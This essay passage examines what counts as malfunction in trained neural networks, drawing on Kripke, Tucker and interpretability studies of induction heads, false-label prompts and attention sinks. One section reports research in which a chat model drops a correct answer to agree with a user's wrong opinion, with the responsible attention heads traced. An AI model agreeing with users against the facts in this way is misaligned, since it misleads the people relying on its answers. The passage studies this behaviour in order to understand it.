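For example, computers round numbers in a neural network's arithmetic, so the order of a sum can affect its result. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds 100, it rounds 100.8 to 101. Two chips that run the same weights but add in different orders can therefore give different answers when the network's two best options have almost equal scores. *Neural Network Verification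 is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes a related mismatch, in which researchers use exact real numbers to verify a network that was trained with rounded ones.

One could argue that the developers made a design error by not fixing the order of addition. But any failure could count as a design error if we expect engineers to anticipate everything. De Haas and Houkes note that the original argument already gives software engineers broader responsibilities than the makers of other artefacts.

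### When nobody designed the procedure

The developers of the digit-comparing network had much less control than an ordinary programmer. They chose an architecture, a set of examples and a loss, the measure of error that training reduces. They wrote no algorithm for comparing numbers and no specification for any component. *Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* (2026) contrasts conventional programs, which fail at an identifiable line, with deep networks, where the cause of an error is spread across the weights. The program that adds instead of multiplying has a plus sign in the wrong place. The digit-comparing network may have no weight that anyone would call a mistake, since its weights together give the right answer on every training pair.

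One way to preserve the argument of Floridi and colleagues is to treat the weights themselves as the design. Every intact copy of the network then satisfies its design, and the answer 9 is correct, even though nobody intended that design. But this makes correctness trivial, because any other answer the network gave would also have been correct.

The alternative is to blame the choices people made. The training data contained no one-digit numbers, and the deployment was careless, since the developers could have rejected one-digit numbers or written 9 as 09. The loss is harder to blame because the digit comparison makes no errors on the training pairs. Penalising errors on those pairs more heavily would not have ruled out this procedure, although an added penalty for, say, large weights might have led training to a different one. "The design was wrong" could therefore refer to several decisions,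 perhaps by different people, and changing any one of them might have prevented the error.

Training also makes it less obvious what counts as a copy of a program. Suppose the developers train twenty networks on the same data from different random starting weights. Nineteen learn to put a zero in front of one-digit numbers, and one does not. That one is less reliable than expected of a network made this way, so it seems to dysfunction just as the damaged starter motor does. Floridi and colleagues could reply that each set of weights is a separate type of software. But their definition of dysfunction leaves the choice of type to the analyst, and for some purposes it is natural to treat training as a manufacturing process that occasionally yields a bad product.

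None of this gives a component its own standard. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) tries to derive one from the purpose of the whole network. It disputes Hurshman's 2024 argument that the components of opaque networks lack functions based on intentions because engineers have no beliefs about how those components work. It says that a system has a "deployment function" to do whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, and that anything a component does that contributes to the system's function is a function of that component. For example, Roman concrete lasts in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans wanted concrete that would last, so the minerals had the function of forming these structures, even though the Romans didn't know about them. Unlike a selected-effects function, a deployment function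 does not depend on how training shaped the component.

According to the paper, a component malfunctions if it fails to make its characteristic contribution. It is unclear whether the digit comparison malfunctions on 9 and 10, because its characteristic contribution could be comparing digits from the left, which it does, or identifying the larger number, which it does not.

### Whether a mathematical function can err

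Buijsman argues in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* that trained models are abstract, mathematical objects. Training fits the data with a function that maps inputs to outputs. Physical causes operate in the computer that runs the model but, strictly speaking, not in the model itself. One might conclude that a trained model cannot err, because the function that takes 9 and 10 to 9 is as legitimate mathematically as the one that takes them to 10.

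This conclusion is true but settles little. A function that cannot err can still be the wrong one for a job, and Buijsman himself draws on accounts of software as an abstract artefact that people create for an intended purpose. He also distinguishes the abstract model from its physical implementations. The two produce the same outputs only if the code has no bugs and the hardware works properly. So even if the model cannot malfunction, the computer that runs it can. But to say that the computer has malfunctioned, we have to know which function it was supposed to compute.

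### Kripke on machines that break down

The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that we cannot determine this from a machine's physical properties. He presented the argument in lectures in the early 1980s to criticize the view that mental states are like the states of a computer program. The main exposition is Buechner's *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011), which draws on a transcript and tape recordings. Buechner explains in *Does Kripke’s Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View* (2018) that the exposition does not separate his own points from Kripke's, except in direct quotations.

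The argument uses an invented operation called quaddition. When both numbers are below 57, quaddition gives their ordinary sum, and otherwise it gives 5.

| Inputs | Addition | Quaddition |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Suppose a machine has only received numbers below 57 and has always returned their sum. It now receives 68 and 57, and returns 5. If it is an adding machine, it has malfunctioned, but if it is a quadding machine, it is working correctly. If it had returned 125, the verdicts would be reversed. Feser (2012) points out in *Kripke contra computationalism* that whether the 5 is a malfunction depends on which program the machine is running. We therefore cannot show that it is an adding machine by calling the 5 a malfunction.

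Every real machine has limited memory and eventually wears out, so none gives the right sum for all numbers. Some idealisation is therefore unavoidable, and it seems natural to answer that an adding machine is one that would give the right sum if it did not break down. Kripke responds that a machine malfunctions if it does not do what it is supposed to do, and physics does not describe what things are supposed to do. "Malfunctioning" is short for "malfunctioning if considered as an implementation of a certain program". Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, considers this response the most important point in the argument. Buechner presents the result as a circle, in which we know which function a machine computes only if we idealise its behaviour, and we can idealise its behaviour only if we already know which function it computes.

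Burgess explains that we rarely notice this because the designers of ordinary computers intended them to run particular algorithms. Developers' intentions can similarly settle what a whole trained network should compute, but not what its components should compute. A researcher can examine the digit comparison and find that it will favour 9 over 10, which answers the practical question of which rule the network follows on new inputs. However, examining the component more closely will not answer Kripke's question of whether it should favour 9.

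*Kripke on functionalism and automata* (Stabler, 1987) replies that a small addition to the usual definition of physical computation avoids the circle. One could try, for instance, to specify working conditions in physical terms, such as a range of temperatures and voltages, without mentioning addition. A machine that returned 125 for 68 and 57 within that range, and 5 only when it overheated, would still count as an adding machine when it overheated. A defender of Kripke would ask why the machine's behavior when cool sets the standard, rather than its behavior when hot. Even if there is a good answer, it helps only with breakdowns. The digit-comparing network picks 9 over 10 under normal working conditions, so this standard would make 9 the correct output.

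### Miscomputing and not computing

Tucker's *Miscomputing Individualistically* distinguishes what a system computes from what it should compute. He argues that a system's internal structure determines what it computes, including what it would do with inputs it never receives. What it should compute depends at least partly on something outside it, such as a designer's intentions, its evolutionary history or its role in a larger system. A system miscomputes when it computes something it should not. If its battery dies, it fails but does not miscompute, because it is not computing.

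Tucker regards miscomputation as a special kind of malfunction and criticises earlier writers, including Fresco and Primiero, for conflating the two. But *Miscomputation* (Fresco and Primiero 2013) does distinguish them, treating malfunction, in the sense usual among philosophers of artefacts, as just one type of miscomputation.

On Tucker's account, a device miscomputes if its designer meant it to distinguish three ranges of voltage but mistakenly built it to distinguish only two. The program that adds instead of multiplying would therefore miscompute, whereas Floridi and colleagues deny that any copy of it malfunctions. Both sides can agree that it returns 7 for 3 and 4 and that its author wanted 12. They disagree about whether to judge the copy by what the author intended or by what the author wrote. Tucker's choice is more useful for a network that nobody wrote in this sense, because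 the network could fail only by the standard of what its developers intended.

If the developers want the network to pick the larger number, it miscomputes when it picks 9 over 10, even though it is undamaged. It does not compute at all if someone cuts the power.

The account is less definite about the component. Tucker requires that we can state what a part should do without mentioning the larger system. "Given more than 5 volts, output more than 5 volts" is acceptable, but "output whatever makes the larger system work" is not. Even with this restriction, the network's purpose leaves open whether the digit comparison should favour 10 or another component should override it, so it does not determine whether the digit comparison miscomputes.

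### A corrupted weight and an unfamiliar input

Hardware faults are much less controversial. Suppose again that a memory fault alters one weight, and the network picks 47 over 52. The effect depends on which bit (a stored 0 or 1) the fault changes. In the common 32-bit format, changing one particular bit turns a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38, large enough to outweigh everything else in the calculation. Changing the last bit shifts the same weight by only about 0.00000006, which probably won't affect any answer.

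| | Corrupted network, given 47 and 52 | Intact network, given 9 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Its answer | 47 | 9 |
| Answer of another intact copy | 52 | 9 |
| Does "compares digits from the left" still describe it? | no | yes |
| Effect of reloading the stored weights | corrects the answer | none |

Everyone in the dispute can accept that something in the corrupted network has malfunctioned. Floridi and colleagues count any hardware failure that disrupts a computer's expected behaviour as an operational malfunction, but they call it debatable whether the software also malfunctions when a memory register goes wrong or the disc holding the program is scratched. For Tucker, the altered network would be like a brain with a lesion, which computes something different from what it should.

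Kripke's point still applies, since the machine malfunctions only relative to the program it was supposed to run. But here we can say which program that was, because the developers meant the machine to use the weights in a particular file, even if they did not know what procedure those weights carry out. The file serves as a specification for every copy, and the developers can check a copy against it number by number.

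Such a check will not reveal why the network gets 9 and 10 wrong. If a second machine with a verified copy of the weights also picks 9, replacing the memory will not help. The developers will have to retrain the network, change how they write the numbers, or stop people from using it on numbers of different lengths.

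## Induction heads that copy wrong answers

The digit-comparing component is invented, but researchers understand some components of real language models almost as well. One is the induction head, which continues a text by copying from earlier in it. This usually helps a model predict text, but the head can also copy mistakes in the earlier text. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the head is for.

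### How an induction head completes a sentence

Researchers at Anthropic discovered induction heads in very small transformers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) then studied them in 34 models of various sizes. The mechanism needs two attention heads, a "previous-token head" in an early layer and an induction head in a later one.

Suppose a model must continue the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", where each word and the full stop is one token. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into five steps. A head "attends" to a token when it gives that token a large weight.

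1. At "sat", the previous-token head attends to the token just before it, "cat".
2. The previous-token head writes a record of "cat" into the stream of "sat", which now holds both the word itself and the word before it.
3. At the final "cat", the induction head computes its query from the current word. It computes each token's key from the record of the word before that token, and each value from the token itself.
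4. The query matches the key at "sat", because "sat" is the only token that came after an earlier "cat". The induction head therefore attends to "sat".
5. The induction head copies "sat" into the stream of the final "cat", which raises the model's score for "sat" as the next token.

In the fourth step, suppose *q*·*k*/√*d* is 6 for "sat" and 0 for the other eight tokens. The weight on "sat" is then e^6/(e^6 + 8), or about 0.98. After the model adds "sat", the same steps lead to "on" and then to the rest of the sentence.

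The steps work for any words. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, which the model has almost certainly never seen. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time and raise that token's score. They note that the rule can work outside the training distribution as long as patterns from early in a text still hold later in it. This requirement is a good candidate for one of the head's Normal conditions in Millikan's sense.

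Olsson and colleagues also propose that large models contain a looser version of induction heads, which matches tokens that are similar rather than identical. They think such heads may account for most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt. The evidence is causal in small models, where removing induction heads greatly reduced this ability, but mainly correlational in large ones.

### Prompts with false labels

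Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, studied what happens when the text to be copied is wrong. They gave models prompts containing a series of labelled examples followed by one unlabelled item. They labelled every example correctly in some prompts and consistently swapped the labels in others, so that every item of one category carried the name of another.

One of their tasks is to sort objects into plants or vegetables, sports, and animals. In a false prompt, tomato, garlic and kale might all be labeled "sport". Every label is wrong and no two categories share one, so sports must then be labeled "animal" and animals "plant/vegetable". A short false prompt would be "tomato: sport. hockey: animal. garlic: sport. horse: plant/vegetable. kale: sport. beet:".

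A head that matches only identical tokens would find no earlier "beet" here, so Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that match by category. Because tomato, garlic and kale are vegetables like beet, such a head attends to the labels after them and raises the score of "sport". Halawi and colleagues call this a false induction head.

The score used to find these heads is the weight a head gives to labels of items in the same category as the one being classified, minus the weight it gives to all other labels divided by the number of other categories. Suppose there are three categories, the item is a sport, and a head gives 0.25 to each of the three "sport" labels and 0.05 to each of the other two labels. Its score is 0.75 − 0.10/2 = 0.70. A head that divided its weight equally among the three categories would score zero.

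The most detailed results come from GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights. Over 14 realistic tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, its average accuracy was 65.5% with correct labels and 37.4% with false ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it increasingly chose the label that the swap would assign, and after 40 examples it did so twice as often as at the start, so the false labels did more than confuse it.

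Halawi and colleagues also read the model's prediction at intermediate layers by applying the network's last step to the stream early. Accuracy was similar for correct and false prompts until about the thirteenth layer, then diverged. Removing all attention heads after layer 16 raised accuracy on false prompts from 37.4% to 47.6%. Removing the other main components of those layers, which process each token separately, raised it only to 38.0%.

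They then ablated the five heads with the highest scores, about 1% of the model's heads, by setting their outputs to zero. This cut the accuracy gap between correct and false prompts by 38.9% on average and lowered accuracy on correct prompts by only about one percentage point. Ablating five random heads barely helped. They had chosen the five heads using only the sorting task, so the effect on the other 14 tasks is good evidence that the heads' role is not specific to sorting.

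Most of the gap remained, however. Halawi and colleagues suggest that they may have missed some components, or that setting a head's output to zero puts the rest of the network in a state that never occurred in training. The small loss on correct prompts might mean that the five heads do little there, or that other heads can replace them. Singh and colleagues found such redundancy in their small networks, where removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about 1%, although that head alone could reach 98% accuracy.

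### When following the examples is the right answer

A false induction head that promotes "sport" as the answer for beet succeeds if its function is to continue patterns, but fails if its function is to give true answers. Its steps are the same either way, and nothing in the head has changed since training.

Researchers judge answers to similar prompts by different standards. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave models sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, then asked for 3+3 and counted 7 as correct.

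| Prompt | Answer that fits the examples | Answer that fits ordinary facts | Answer counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| tomato: sport, garlic: sport, beet: | sport | plant/vegetable | plant/vegetable |
| 1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3= | 7 | 6 | 7 |

All six models tested could do this to some extent, and the two best were nearly perfect after eight examples. Ye and colleagues kept the answer out of the examples in this test, so the models could not have copied it, and an ordinary induction head would not have helped.

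Researchers traced the extra 1 in answers such as "1+1=3" to three groups of heads in Gemma-2, a model with nine billion weights. At the "=" in "1+1=", the model has already computed a tentative answer of 2. When the text gives 3 instead, previous-token heads seem to register the difference. At the last "=", "function induction heads" attend to the earlier answers and retrieve the instruction to add 1. Heads in the last two layers then seem to combine the results. The circuit resembles an ordinary induction circuit, but it passes on an operation instead of a token.

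Several heads each perform part of the operation. For an input digit *x*, one head raises the score of *x* + 1, another lowers the score of *x* − 1, and others lower the score of *x* itself or raise the scores of all the digits above it. Together, these effects favour *x* + 1.

Ye and colleagues then replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with the outputs those heads produce on ordinary sums. Accuracy on the altered task fell from 86% to zero, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Halawi and colleagues had also made a model follow its examples less by disabling a few heads, which they presented as a way to reduce harmful imitation. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, the same kind of change removed a useful ability.

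A person who writes 1+1=3 and 2+2=5 has plainly invented a game, whereas a person who labels tomatoes "sport" may have made a mistake. Halawi and colleagues give the realistic example of an inexperienced programmer who keeps using the wrong name for a method and gets more code with the same error. The two prompts could therefore be said to differ in meaning, but someone could also write the sorting prompt as a game, using exactly the same words. The head would receive the same input, and only the user's intention would differ.

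Halawi and colleagues tested whether the model simply treats the labels as new names. In a task about film reviews, they replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with the arbitrary letters "A" and "B". Even when the examples were false, predictions from intermediate layers were better than chance with the ordinary words, but not with the letters. The usual meaning of the labels therefore affects the model's processing. This is evidence that information about the true answer is present before the late heads act, but it does not show that the function of those heads is to preserve it.

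### Which purpose the training history supports

GPT-J's training gives some support to the idea that the heads' purpose is to continue patterns. The model learned by predicting the next token in existing text, so its predictions were always scored against the token that actually came next. If a web page repeatedly misspells a name, or a character in a story calls every vegetable a sport, copying the earlier text produces a lower error than predicting the correct word.

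The digit-comparing component's training pairs were consistent with both of its possible functions, but ordinary text contains cases where continuing a pattern and telling the truth require different outputs. All such cases support the view that an induction head's function is to copy, though how many there are and how much they affected any particular head are empirical questions.

Repetition contributed more directly to the head's success than truth did. Most repeated statements are accurate, so someone could argue that the head's purpose is to pass on true statements, since it succeeded mainly by doing so. But their truth lowered the error only by making the same statement likely to appear again. Halawi and colleagues also found that stopping some models before their last layers improved accuracy even when the labels were correct. They interpret this as a possible mismatch between predicting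 text and solving the tasks in the prompt, which is a further sign that predicting text and conveying truth are different purposes.

Even if the head's function is to continue patterns, it's not obvious that "sport" is a success. The head's Normal condition is that earlier patterns hold later in the text. If the next word came from the author who mislabelled the tomato, garlic and kale, "sport" would be the best guess. If it came from a teacher's answer key, the condition would not hold and the head would misfire. The experiment's text has no actual next word, and the researchers chose what to count as correct.

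Developers usually train chat models further, on examples of good answers or on people's ratings of answers. If true answers earn better ratings, this training could give a copying head a new function. Halawi and colleagues tested three models further trained on instructions, and all three still lost accuracy in their late layers on false prompts. On this view, their copying heads would be performing the new function badly, but GPT-J's heads would not be, because GPT-J had only the original training.

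Predictions here depend more on which purpose we assume than on whether we reason from a purpose or from the circuit's steps. If a prompt labels vegetables as "sport" and we assume the model gives correct answers, we predict "plant/vegetable" for beet, and such predictions are often wrong. If we assume it continues patterns, we predict "sport" without needing to know about attention heads. Knowing the steps helps more when a prompt mixes correct and false labels. When half the labels are correct, a false induction head finds both "sport" and "plant/vegetable" after earlier vegetables, so it should favour the wrong label less strongly. Consistent with this, GPT-J's accuracy on such prompts was only 12 percentage points below its accuracy with correct labels, compared with 28 points below when every label was false. Researchers can also use the steps to identify which heads to ablate.

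### When the copying itself is inaccurate

A false induction head accurately copies wrong labels. Other heads make copying errors, which are failures even if the heads' only function is to continue patterns.

Singh and colleagues trained two-layer networks on a simple task with handwritten characters. Each prompt shows two characters, each followed by an arbitrary label, then shows one of the characters again, and the network has to give that character's label. With all its heads working, one network was right 99.99% of the time.

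They then tested the heads in the second layer one at a time, with the others turned off. The strongest, Head 3, was wrong on 1,553 of the 78,400 training prompts. When they forced it to attend to the correct label, the number of errors fell to 58. Most of its errors therefore arose in finding the matching character, but it sometimes passed on the wrong label even when it attended to the right one, and these errors were concentrated on two of the five labels. Head 7 was much worse. Even with its attention corrected in the same way, it was right only 71% of the time.

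Head 7 copies less reliably than other induction heads, but it may not be dysfunctional as Floridi and colleagues define the term. It may never have copied any better, in which case it has not lost an ability. Singh and colleagues also tested it with the other heads turned off, which never happened in training. In the full network, its weak contribution is added to stronger ones and does little harm.

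Head 7's function may also be narrower than copying every label. Singh and colleagues considered whether later heads learn to correct earlier heads' errors, which would fit the idea that heads form a population in Garson's sense. They concluded that the evidence was mixed. Heads 1 and 5 became strong after Head 3 and made almost no copying errors on the two labels that Head 3 copied worst. But the other heads tended to do worse than usual on the prompts that Head 3 got wrong, as if those prompts were simply harder. If the hypothesis is right, a head that specialises in two labels is not necessarily failing when it copies the others badly.

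*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) studies a different source of error, using a task named after the flip-flop, an electronic circuit that stores one bit until a new one replaces it. The model reads a sequence of instructions to write, ignore or read a bit, and at every "read" it must give the bit most recently written. A small transformer can in principle do this, but trained transformers make occasional errors, especially on sequences unlike those in training. The paper calls these errors attention glitches.

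The paper analyses the dilution of attention as one cause. In the cat sentence, a score of 6 for "sat" and 0 for the eight other tokens put 98% of the weight on "sat". With 1,000 other tokens, the same scores would put only 29% of the weight there, and with 10,000 others only 4%. The right token still gets more weight than any other single token, but the average that the head passes on comes mostly from irrelevant tokens. Training could increase the difference between the scores, but if that difference has a limit, the right token's weight will still become small in a long enough text.

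A head that fails in this way still applies the same formula with the same weights. It misfires, because its success depended on the text being short enough. Predicting this failure requires the formula and the approximate size of the scores. The purpose "copy the right token" and the five-step description of an induction head are not enough, because neither includes the number of competing tokens.

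### Loops with more than one cause

Induction heads are good at repeating whole sequences, so they are an obvious possible cause when a model gets stuck repeating a phrase. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, tested whether such loops have a single cause. They gave the Pythia family of models the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences and always took the most probable next token. In the experiment they describe in most detail, 82% of the continuations fell into a loop.

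They then made a second set of prompts by presenting each looped phrase twice, as a pattern to copy. The model produced the same loops from both sets. After ordinary text, it gave the repeated tokens a high probability from the beginning, but when it had a pattern to copy, the probabilities started much lower and rose with each repetition.

Two heads favoured the loop in both conditions, a third did so mainly after ordinary text, and a fourth mainly when there was a pattern to copy. After ordinary text, the two shared heads peaked only once the phrase had appeared twice. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that the loop starts in some other way and then provides a pattern for the copying heads to continue. Their evidence is weaker than evidence from an ablation, because they estimated which token each head favoured without removing any heads.

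If they are right, a loop is not by itself evidence that an induction head has malfunctioned. The copying heads may become active only after something else has started the loop, and by then the earlier text does predict the later text.

### Agreement that is not copying

Chat models sometimes abandon a correct answer when the user states a wrong one. A user might ask a multiple-choice question whose answer is helium and add, "I believe the answer is (B)", where B is hydrogen. If the model then answers B, it may look as though an induction head has copied the letter.

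In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that make a model agree with a user's wrong opinion. They selected questions that a model answered correctly when asked plainly but incorrectly after the user gave an opinion. They then replaced individual heads' outputs with those the same heads produced on the plain question. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with eight billion weights, some heads in fairly early layers had a strong effect. Replacing the outputs of only four of these "opinion heads" reduced the rate of agreement from 100% to 13.5%.

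Chen and colleagues had the user describe hydrogen as the lightest and most abundant element instead of naming it or giving its letter. The user's opinion then shared no words with the answer, so these heads should have mattered much less if they merely copied tokens. The model agreed with such descriptions even more often than with letters, and eight of the ten strongest heads were the same in both cases.

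They also ran the test with repeated random tokens on all 1,024 heads in the model. Seven heads scored in the top 5% both for attending to the right token and for raising its score, but none of the ten strongest opinion heads did. These ten are therefore not induction heads in the usual sense. A looser kind of induction head, such as one that matches vegetables with other vegetables, might also fail this test, but the results with descriptions make copying a poor explanation.

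Opinion heads seem to indicate which option the user prefers, and later heads then look up that option in the prompt. Chen and colleagues tested this by moving a head's output from one question to an unrelated one. Outputs from the later heads that retrieve the answer carried over much of the first question's wrong answer, making it more probable in the second. Outputs from opinion heads had only about a fifth of this effect.

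"Agrees with the user" accurately describes the model's behaviour, but it covers cases with different causes. When the user asked "Are you sure?" without proposing an answer, only four of the ten most influential early heads were the same as when the user proposed one. Several of the others carried information about the model's original answer and appeared to suppress it. Ablating the opinion heads might therefore not stop the model from changing its answer under other kinds of pressure.

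Seven of the chat model's ten strongest opinion heads were already among the ten strongest in Llama before chat training. On average, these ten heads had more than twice their earlier effect in the chat model. Later training may have strengthened them because of what they do, even though the developers presumably did not want false agreement. But the stronger effect does not show which consequence of the heads' behaviour training favoured. If users in the training examples were usually right, or usually gave information that the model needed, training may have strengthened the heads because they passed on useful information.

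## A first-token detector that responds to repeated words

Copying heads can keep a model stuck on a phrase, but a model asked to repeat one word many times may do so for a while and then drift into unrelated text. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) gave the open model Pythia the word "as" 50 times, and it continued with an explanation of 3D printing. They call this repeated-token divergence and trace it to neurons that normally respond to the first token of a text. They describe the layer that feeds those neurons as "aiming to identify the first token", which makes its response to repeated words sound like a malfunction.

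### Why models attend to the first token

Many attention heads give a large weight to the first token of a text, whatever word it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Many models put a special start token before every text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt went to this token in a Llama model with 405 billion parameters.

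One explanation is that a head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to still has to put its weight somewhere. Putting it on the first token has little effect, because that token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens, as Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. If ordinary value vectors have length 1 and the first token's has length 0.05, a head that gives the first token 95% of its weight passes on a vector of length at most 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1, or about 0.1, and so changes the current token's stream very little. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that works this way. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token.

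Barbero and colleagues think that sinks also prevent "over-mixing". Each layer blends information from different tokens, and after many layers the tokens' streams could become too similar to tell apart. Changing one word of a prompt from "greatest" to "best" affected the other tokens' streams much more when they removed the start token.

Trained models come to depend on their sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes how Xiao and colleagues, who named the phenomenon, tried to save memory by letting a model attend only to recent tokens. Once the model could no longer attend to the first few tokens, its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by orders of magnitude. Keeping four of those tokens brought perplexity back down to its earlier level. But models can also learn to work without sinks. Gu and colleagues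 trained models of up to a billion parameters with a different attention formula, in which the attention weights need not sum to one, and no sinks appeared.

### How the first token becomes a sink

Yona and colleagues worked out the mechanism mainly in the seven-billion-weight version of LLaMA-2. It begins in the first attention layer. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In this layer, a token's query and its own key are nearly at right angles, so their dot product is close to zero and the heads give more weight to other tokens. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so it puts all its weight on itself and receives only its own value vector, whereas each later token receives a mixture. This difference is clear enough for a single neuron to separate first tokens from all others.

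After each attention layer, a block of neurons processes every token separately. In the second of these blocks, one or two "sink neurons" respond to the mark and add very large numbers to the first token's stream. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also singles out one of these neurons, number 7890. Most of its output weights are near zero and a few are large, so it mainly affects a few entries of the vector.

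Later layers rescale each token's vector before they compute keys from it. Because a few huge entries dominate the first token's vector, its keys point in an unusual direction, close to the queries of most other tokens. The first token therefore gets a high attention score and a large attention weight.

None of these steps depends on which word comes first or uses a number for the token's position. LLaMA-2 encodes position by rotating queries and keys, which affects how much weight each token gets but not the value vectors that the head averages.

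### Why a long run looks like a single token

Suppose a prompt consists of 10 different tokens followed by the word "poem" 500 times, and a head in the first layer gives every token the same weight. At the last "poem", the repeats receive 500/510 of the weight, or about 98%. Their value vectors are identical, because in the first layer these depend only on the word. The head's average is therefore about 98% the value vector of "poem" and 2% the value vectors of the other tokens. If "poem" had been the first token of a text, the average would have been 100% the value vector of "poem", so the sink neurons receive nearly the same input in both cases.

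Heads that score other tokens higher than "poem" slow this dilution but don't stop it. If each of the 10 other tokens scores 3 higher than each "poem", each of those tokens gets e^3, or about 20, times as much weight as a single "poem".

| Number of repeats | Weight on the repeats if all scores are equal | Weight on the repeats if the 10 other tokens score 3 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 5% |
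| 500 | 98% | 71% |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 98% |

Yona and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Informally, if the tokens before the run stay fixed and the number of repeats grows without limit, the vector of the last repeat approaches the one that the same word would have if it were the whole input. For a network with one layer, the proof shows that the head's output differs from the single-word output by at most

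2*rk*·e^*δ* / *n*,

where *k* is the number of tokens before the run, *n* the number of repeats, *r* the length of the longest value vector and *δ* a limit on how far the scores can differ. Doubling the number of repeats halves this bound. The proof for deeper networks is less complete. It treats a token's next state as depending only on its present state, although attention also draws on earlier tokens. The gap is probably fixable, since nearly all of those tokens are repeats in nearly the same state, and the explanation of the sinks needs only the first layer.

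The theorem doesn't give the number of repeats needed in practice. In LLaMA-2, Yona and colleagues compared the first layer's output for a single word with its output for the same word repeated up to 500 times after a short introduction. The two outputs became very similar within that range.

Gu and colleagues tested prompts made of one repeated token. In LLaMA-2, 92% of heads used the first token as a sink on ordinary text, but none did on these prompts. Every repeat had the large activation, so no single token stood out and attention spread across all of them. In GPT-2 XL, the figure fell only from 77% to 62%. GPT-2 adds a different learned vector at each position, so repeats of a token enter the model as different vectors, and this explanation does not apply in the same form.

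### Evidence from ablation

To find the sink neurons, Yona and colleagues ranked neurons by how much they contributed to the start token's stream, then set the outputs of the top candidates to zero. This greatly reduced the large activations both at the start token and in long runs of a repeated word, so the same neurons produce both. The researchers found such neurons in four models.

| Model | Repeats needed to produce a sink | Sink neurons | Layer |
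|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B | 450 | 1 | third |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 1,000 | 2 | second |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 2 | second |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 1,200 | 2 | second |

The rest of the account has weaker support. Yona and colleagues observed the first layer's preference for other tokens only in LLaMA-2, and even there, repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" did not produce sinks. The theorem covers these words too, but it guarantees a resemblance only in the limit. It is also less certain that extra sinks lead to unrelated text, because the evidence consists of sample outputs, not a measured rate of drift. Yona and colleagues also don't know why such prompts sometimes make models reproduce text from their training data.

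Yona and colleagues also used their analysis of the first layer to find other inputs, without a repeated word, that activate the same neurons. This strengthens their case considerably, because an explanation of repeated-token divergence alone could have been built to fit what researchers had already discovered in 2023, before anyone knew the mechanism. Describing the layer as a first-token detector would have given them no reason to look for the other inputs.

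### Later work on the mechanism

Later experiments support the idea that an unmixed average triggers the sink. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) forced the sixteenth token of ordinary text to attend only to itself. In LLaMA-2, the share of heads that used this token as a sink rose from under 1% to 84%. Li and colleagues got a similar result by preventing one token from attending to any earlier token.

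Kiya and colleagues also tested runs of a repeated word. In Llama-3.2-3B, every token in the run had a large activation, and the activations subsided once a different word appeared. One would expect this if the neurons respond to averages that contain a single value vector. The pattern was clear in three of the five models they tested but weaker in Mistral and Pythia.

Mistral seems to work differently. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the start token and measured how many heads still used the first position as a sink. The share fell only from 94% to 89% in Llama-3.1-8B, but from 87% to 2% in a later version of the Mistral model that Yona and colleagues had studied. This version apparently recognises the start token itself instead of marking whatever token comes first. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) finds another mechanism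 in GPT-2 and concludes that no single one explains sinks in all models.

Some failures on repeated words don't involve attention sinks. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked models to count ten repetitions of "apple". The smallest Llama model answered 8, although its internal values encoded the correct count almost perfectly. Its attention did not concentrate on a few of the repeated words. Instead, a late block of neurons overwrote the correct count, and ablating that block changed the answer. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, repeated words up to 30 times and found that the repeated block received more total attention as it grew, but does not claim that this has the same cause as repeated-token divergence.

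### Is the layer for finding the first token?

Yona and colleagues describe the first layer both as aiming to identify the first token and as really identifying inputs that consist of a single token. Both descriptions fit ordinary text, but they differ on the five-hundredth "poem". The first implies that the layer won't mark it, because it isn't the first token. The second implies that the layer will, once we add that a long run of the same token produces nearly the same average as a single token.

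Training may have favoured the mark because it picked out the first token, or, more generally, because it gave later heads a token that they could always attend to and that contributed little when they did. The first token is convenient for this because every later token can attend to it. On the second view, the layer's function is to provide somewhere to put spare attention, and the first position is merely where this usually happens.

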